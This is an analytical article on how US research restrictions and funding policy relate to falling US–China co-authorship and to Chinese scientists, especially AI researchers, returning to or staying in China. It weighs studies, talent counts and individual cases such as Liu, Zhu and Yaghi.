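Liu Shaoshan, the robotics researcher who warned of a "talent wall", told Global Times that rules based on nationality, employer and research partners would shrink the pool of people the United States can draw on. He added that science depends on other researchers testing and spreading results, as well as on discovery. A computer science professor at a leading American public university lent some support to the first point, telling The Wire China that his department now found it very hard to attract any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. One department's experience cannot show whether American rules caused the change, since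 good students may also stay in China because its laboratories have improved.

Wang Yiwei, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, argues that politicians in Washington want to preserve a technological monopoly, while scientists know that progress depends on exchange. He thinks American restrictions are unlikely to stop China, because it has enough engineers, industry and opportunities to apply new technology. He says they could instead isolate American scientists from the latest Chinese research.

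Many American scientists oppose the White House budget office's proposed rule for all federal grants, which Wang was discussing. Global Times reported that a Washington Post analysis of 50,000 of the nearly half a million public comments found about 88 per cent negative. But the proposal covers much more than China, so the comments do not measure opposition to its China provisions.

Chinese researchers' growing share of AI and computing papers fits Wang's prediction that China will continue to advance, but the restrictions may still have slowed that advance. The Pentagon says the funding rules are meant to prevent the misappropriation of research that American taxpayers fund, and China could publish more papers whether or not the rules achieve that.

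The isolation Wang predicts is partial so far. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that innovations by the Chinese company DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have changed how others in the industry work. American researchers can read a Chinese paper or download an openly released model without working with the people who produced it. They are more likely to miss what colleagues learn from each other in person, such as which experiments failed. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who was NeurIPS's communications chair in 2025, says people now worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

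Zhou Mi, the commerce ministry researcher, told China Daily that adding universities outside the traditional defence sector to the Pentagon's list would make it increasingly difficult for them to sustain partnerships with American institutions. This is almost certainly true, because the list is meant to discourage such partnerships. It is also hard to reconcile with Wang's confidence. If Chinese universities are losing partnerships they value, the restrictions are harming China in some way, and Wang concedes that both countries would lose the chance to combine their strengths.

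### Disagreement among researchers

Outside state media, AI researchers sound less certain, and some of their worries concern Chinese institutions. The scientists who feared looking "politically incorrect" were worried about consequences in China, not American sanctions. They would say so only anonymously, and it is hard to find named scholars in mainland China who have publicly criticized CAST's decision.

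Some more cautious disagreement appears in public. Lijun Wu, a Chinese research scientist on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote on the social network Xiaohongshu that the dispute had exposed the need for a healthier and "more equal academic evaluation system". He added that researchers could not always tie their destiny to rules "formulated by others". This could be read as support for Chinese self-reliance, but it is also a criticism of a system that lets one foreign conference decide so much about a Chinese career. An Bo, who will be programme chair of IJCAI in 2027, told Leiphone that outside ratings would not damage the conference's standing. As an organiser, he has an interest in attracting papers, but he was also plainly disagreeing with the CCF's downgrade.

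Within about two weeks of the NeurIPS dispute, CAST and other Chinese scientific bodies had approached organisers of AI conferences in China to discuss how to make them more competitive, according to a scientist involved in one of the conferences. Stronger Chinese conferences would protect researchers from sudden American rules. But they could also deepen the separation that Chinese scholars complain about, if Chinese researchers stop submitting to the conferences where they meet American reviewers and colleagues.

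### What co-authorship figures show

Marina Zhang, an associate professor at the University of Technology Sydney, analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years in Web of Science, a large index of academic papers. The share written jointly by Chinese and American researchers has declined in recent years, and collaboration between the two countries on AI peaked in 2019. Zhang told The Wire China that research networks are separating into two clusters, one centred on China and one on the United States.

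The timing is consistent with what Chinese scholars say. The China Initiative began in late 2018, and papers often appear a year or more after their authors start working together, so a drop in collaboration that began then could show up in publications after 2019. But the pandemic, which began in early 2020, kept China's borders largely closed until January 2023 and prevented many of the visits that lead to joint papers. Starting in June 2020, Proclamation 10043 also kept some Chinese graduate students out of the United States. Annual paper counts cannot separate the effects of these causes.

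The joint share of Chinese papers can also fall while the number of joint papers rises. If Chinese output doubled and joint papers increased by half, the joint share would fall by a quarter. Chinese output in computing has grown quickly. Of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, 40 per cent had a corresponding author, the person who handles a paper's publication, based in China. Scott Delman, a director at the association, said this was double the 2020 level. Some Chinese scientists may need American partners less because they have more capable colleagues at home.

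Chinese policy may also have contributed, since Beijing now limits foreign travel by some AI specialists. On the American side, the professor at the public university said that everyone tends to "overreact in order to be on the safe side", and that he is very careful about contacts in China even though his research is public. Such caution can end collaborations that no rule forbids. It is a result of American policy in a broad sense, but it cannot be told apart from a lack of interest by counting joint papers.

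Science and Technology Daily cited work by American economists on the investigations. That work is better evidence of cause, but it measured scientific output rather than co-authorship in AI. The Pentagon and NSF funding bans are too recent to explain a decline that began after 2019.

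## Are scientists returning to China because of the restrictions?

More scientists of Chinese origin now return to China each year than in the 2000s, and returns from the United States accelerated after the China Initiative began in 2018. But the rise started much earlier, and researchers have not established how much of it US restrictions caused. In AI, returnees seem to matter less than graduates who never leave. China's share of the world's top AI researchers has grown because the country educates more of them and more of those graduates work there.

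### How China recruits

China was trying to bring its scientists home long before the United States restricted research ties. By the 2000s many Chinese students were returning after studying abroad, but most of the very best scientists were not. Zweig and Wang write in *Can China Bring Back the Best?* that the Communist Party's Organization Department, which manages the party's personnel, therefore became directly involved in recruitment. In 2008 Li Yuanchao, a member of the Politburo, introduced the Thousand Talents Program. A version for younger researchers, added in 2011, gave each recruit 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), plus 1 to 3 million yuan for research.

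American investigators came to see Thousand Talents, the programme Charles Lieber lied about, as a way of acquiring technology. After 2018 Chinese institutions stopped advertising it, but recruitment continued under other names. Since 2021 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a state funder of basic research, has run a grant scheme for outstanding young scientists who come from overseas. Reuters reported in 2023 that the industry ministry oversaw another successor, Qiming, which recruited in sensitive fields such as semiconductors and typically paid signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan.

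In October 2025 China also introduced the K visa for young foreigners with science and technology degrees, who can apply without an employer or an invitation. Chinese citizens don't need it, but it could help scientists of Chinese origin who have become US citizens, because China does not recognise dual nationality. So far China has had trouble attracting foreign AI researchers, despite large grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

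Chinese universities do much of the recruiting themselves. Lu Wuyuan, a protein chemist who left the University of Maryland for Fudan in 2020, told CNN that they were "bending over backwards" to exploit the opportunity America had given them. He also said he had seen a surge in job applications from overseas. Besides money, a university can offer a senior scientist a department or an institute to run, as Tsinghua did for Jun Liu and Omar Yaghi.

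### Why three scientists moved

Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision and AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, moved to Beijing in 2020 after half a lifetime in the United States. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, present his departure as part of an exodus caused by the China Initiative. Their evidence is an article, widely shared on Chinese social media, that thanked Donald Trump for sending scientists like Zhu home. The article shows how some people in China interpreted the move, but it doesn't establish Zhu's reasons. In The Guardian's *‘I have to do it’* (2025), Zhu emphasised that China had given him resources he could never have got in America.

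Liu, a statistician, gave up a tenured chair at Harvard and joined Tsinghua full-time in August 2025. He grew up on the Tsinghua campus, had been a visiting professor there since 2005 and had led the preparations for its new department of statistics and data science, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. He decided to move shortly before Trump won the 2024 election, so the second Trump administration's funding cuts and visa threats cannot explain his decision. Tsinghua's pay was no better than what he earned in America. Hu Xijin, a commentator and former editor of Global Times, said Liu had told the Wall Street Journal that he wanted to be with his mother and to build the department.

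Liu did complain that anti-Chinese feeling in the United States had made collaboration very difficult, and moving has made it harder still. He had to cancel projects with Harvard colleagues because they might get into trouble for naming him as a co-author, which he called a bit silly.

Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry, is not a returnee. His parents, Palestinian refugees in Jordan, sent him to the United States when he was 15. By July 2026 he had left the University of California, Berkeley, to head a new institute at Tsinghua, where he had been an honorary professor since 2022. The institute will use AI to design materials. The Straits Times' *Nobel-winning US chemist will move to China to lead AI institute* (2026) linked the move to China's large research budgets and Trump's disruption of science funding. Yaghi had earlier called Trump's nationalism "regrettable",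 but the reason he gave for moving, as quoted by Tsinghua, was that he wanted to do more ambitious science. Lieber, who isn't of Chinese origin either, joined Tsinghua after his conviction.

Several news organisations keep lists of such moves. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) covers roughly the first half of the year, and Hu cites a CNN count of at least 85 researchers who had left American jobs for full-time posts in China since the start of 2024. Famous people are overrepresented in these lists, and the lists depend on accurate reporting. In late November the South China Morning Post reported that the neuroscientist Doris Tsao was opening a laboratory in China. The Transmitter's *Contrary to news report, Doris Tsao ‘not moving to China’* (2026) reports her reply that she was staying in California to start a new research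 organisation.

### Counting the returnees

Ru, Tang and co-authors (2026) have produced the longest series on scientists returning to China. They used more than 600,000 papers published in highly selective journals between 2003 and 2022, guessed each author's ethnicity from the name, and counted a return whenever an ethnically Chinese scientist's affiliation changed from an institution abroad to one in China. By this measure, 31 scientists returned in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, according to the summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026). Nearly 10,000 returned in total, more than half of them from the United States.

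The journals cover chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science, so the figures provide little evidence about AI researchers, who publish mainly at conferences. The series also ends before the second Trump administration. Some of the increase may reflect returnees becoming more likely to publish in these journals, since China's presence in them grew more than fivefold over the period.

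Ru and colleagues also found that between 2003 and 2022, US-based scientists with above-average citation records became about 3 percentage points more likely to return relative to their less-cited peers. Almost all of this change came from chemistry. Returning chemists went on to outperform similar scientists who had stayed in the United States, but returning life scientists fell behind. So claims that America is losing its best scientists are better supported for chemistry than for science as a whole.

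Xie and colleagues provide more useful evidence on the effect of the China Initiative because they compared returns from the United States before and after 2018. They tracked affiliations in more than 2.3 million papers and expressed each year's returns as a multiple of the 2005–2010 level. By 2018, returns had already reached 4 to 5 times that level among junior scientists and 3 to 4 times among those with at least 25 publications. By 2021, both groups had reached 5 to 6 times in engineering and computer science and in mathematics and the physical sciences, while returns of junior life scientists slowed. Lo reported in the South China Morning Post that at least 1,400 scientists of Chinese descent switched from American to Chinese institutions in 2021. That number is similar to Ru's figure for 2022, but it covers more fields and only departures from the United States.

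The acceleration fits the claim that prosecutions drove scientists out. But Chinese research budgets were growing at the same time, the pandemic disrupted travel and jobs, and Xie and colleagues had no comparison group of Chinese scientists in countries without a China Initiative. A change of affiliation may not always mean a move, either, because some scientists held posts in both countries and could have dropped the American one under scrutiny. In a later version of the study, the researchers identified 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States and left for China or elsewhere, and concluded that the China Initiative had accelerated departures, according to another brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

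*Caught in the Crossfire* also contains the survey that China Daily's columnist cited as evidence of a chilling effect. Respondents who had thought about leaving the United States were not necessarily thinking of China, and 89 per cent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Among the reasons respondents gave for feeling unsafe were government investigations (67 per cent) and anti-Asian hate and violence (65 per cent). The researchers ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, and could not draw a random sample. They warn that the likely biases exaggerate the China Initiative's effect. They also say that only a very small share of Chinese-American scientists have returned to China.

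The newest figure, reported by both Guancha and Hu, is that 668 tenured or tenure-track scientists of Chinese descent left American institutions between 2022 and 2026 for institutions in other countries, including China. Both took it from a Wall Street Journal article of 14 November 2026, which attributed it to preliminary data from researchers at Princeton and Harvard. Those researchers do not appear to have published the data, so this figure is the hardest to check, and it is unclear how many of the 668 went to China or whether departures sped up during the period. The total averages roughly 130 a year over the five years, out of thousands of such professors.

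### Where AI researchers work

The best data on AI come from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2026. They treated researchers with papers at the NeurIPS 2025 conference as the field's elite. They traced more than 10,000 of these 25,677 researchers, using the career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the conference's submission site (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The share working in China rose from 27.1 per cent in 2022 to 40.6 per cent in 2025, while the US share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent (The Information, *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*).

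The 2022 figures come from a much smaller sample, so small differences between the two years mean little, but this difference is large. The study may understate American strength because it misses researchers at companies that no longer publish their best work.

Ma and Yang define researchers' origin by where they took their first degree. Of the 2025 group, 57 per cent were of Chinese origin, up from 46 per cent three years earlier. Among these Chinese-origin researchers, 69 per cent worked in China, up from 57 per cent. A rough calculation from these shares suggests that about half of China's gain came from the larger number of Chinese graduates in the field and half from the larger proportion working in China. American restrictions could plausibly affect the proportion working in China, but hardly the number of graduates.

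The 69 per cent includes people who never left as well as people who came back, so it does not measure returns. Ma and Yang interpret the increase as more researchers staying in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, citing Economist data, also puts the share at nearly 70 per cent and reports that China increasingly trains leading researchers at home as well as keeping them. The pattern extends beyond AI. Udesky's *The number of China’s elite scientists who have been trained abroad* (2026) describes a study which found that most of China's leading researchers had spent their whole careers in the country.

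Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further, arguing that people who never left China are building its frontier AI and citing DeepSeek, whose team studied entirely in China. That claim is too sweeping, since Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, one of DeepSeek's main Chinese rivals, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University.

The Carnegie study's best-known figure, a 2025 ratio of 30 to 1, compares the number of researchers of Chinese origin in the United States with the number of American origin in China. Ma and Yang put the same ratio at 46 to 1 in 2022. Someone who graduated from Tsinghua, took a doctorate at Stanford and went back to Beijing is counted on neither side. The ratio therefore shows that very few people with American first degrees work in China, but it doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers have gone home. News organisations have disagreed about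 what it counts. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) described it as 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States for every one who moved from there to China, which sounds like a measure of returns.

China's "net loss" of 1,729 researchers in the same study is close to the number in the sample who earned their first degree in China minus the number who work there now. It is not a count of people who left in 2025 either.

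Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 researchers who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions when they published at NeurIPS 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. This period included most of the China Initiative, the pandemic and the start of Proclamation 10043, yet the proportion who stayed was close to the 90 per cent or so that had long been normal for Chinese doctoral students.

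The sample was only 100 people, so the true share leaving for China could easily be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified institutions by where they were headquartered, so a researcher in an American company's Beijing office would count as having stayed. The ten who left were unusually influential. Yang and one other founded start-ups, two became leaders at large technology companies and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

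### Push and pull

The effect of visa rules is easiest to see among people who never reached America. Ma and Yang write that more Chinese AI researchers stay at home, likely because jobs are easier to find in China's booming industry and visas are harder to get, especially for graduate students, a difficulty for which they cite Proclamation 10043. In a Washington Post article summarised by 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), Ma urged the United States to withdraw the proclamation. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, similarly argues that recent policies have reduced the openness that gave America its advantage, and notes that Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019. However, the pandemic began soon after that peak, and Ma and Yang did not measure how much jobs and visas each contributed.

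Prosecutions probably did push some established scientists out of the United States. The timing of the rise in returns fits, and many scientists said they were afraid. But the China Initiative ended in 2022, and more recent departures have another possible cause. In 2025 the Trump administration froze or cancelled nearly $3 billion in grants from the National Institutes of Health and NSF. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026), a survey of 916 young biomedical scientists conducted shortly afterwards, found that the share likely to stay in the United States had fallen by 21 percentage points in six months. The cuts affected scientists of every nationality, and universities in many countries are now recruiting Americans, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026).

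A Chinese-born professor who leaves the US in 2026 may be reacting to lost grants rather than to any rule about China. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, Yisu Zhou, a public policy professor at the Chinese-American Duke Kunshan University near Shanghai, blames Trump's science policy as a whole for speeding up the exodus. Beijing claims that American policy drives scientists away. That may be true of many of these people, but it doesn't show that they left because of restrictions on China.

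According to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Chinese AI and chip companies now give their engineers shares to keep them, and Ma calls the industry that DeepSeek and Moonshot have helped to build "formidable". A decade ago, there were few places in China to train leading AI models. Ageing parents also matter, and Liu looks for promising Chinese scientists in America who want to live closer to theirs.

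These motives are hard to separate even within one person's decision, since an offer from China looks better to a scientist who feels under suspicion in the United States. Comparing the United States with countries that had no similar prosecutions would help. If the rate of return after 2018 rose as much among Chinese scientists in Europe as among those in the United States, China's attractions would be the more likely explanation. The answer for AI may also change, because many of the NeurIPS 2025 authors chose where to study or work years ago, before the latest visa and funding changes.

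### How China receives them

Returnees are not always welcomed. In his column of 15 November 2026, Hu Xijin agreed that the United States was pushing top scientists away, but warned that China might fail to make the most of it. He cited Yuan Junying, a biologist and member of the US National Academy of Sciences who joined a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shanghai full-time in 2020. After she told an interviewer that her blood was Chinese, some bloggers attacked her for staying abroad decades earlier even though the state had paid for her to study there.

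Hu also described complaints that scientists who return in their fifties and sixties are past their best and come back to grab resources or coast towards retirement. He answered that they bring experience, contacts and a sense of which problems are worth pursuing, and said China must not treat them as "science refugees". It is impossible to tell from one commentator's column how common this hostility is, but Hu has little reason to invent it, since he is a prominent nationalist who wants more scientists to come home.

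Scientists who return to China to join a leading AI company there may now need official permission to travel abroad.
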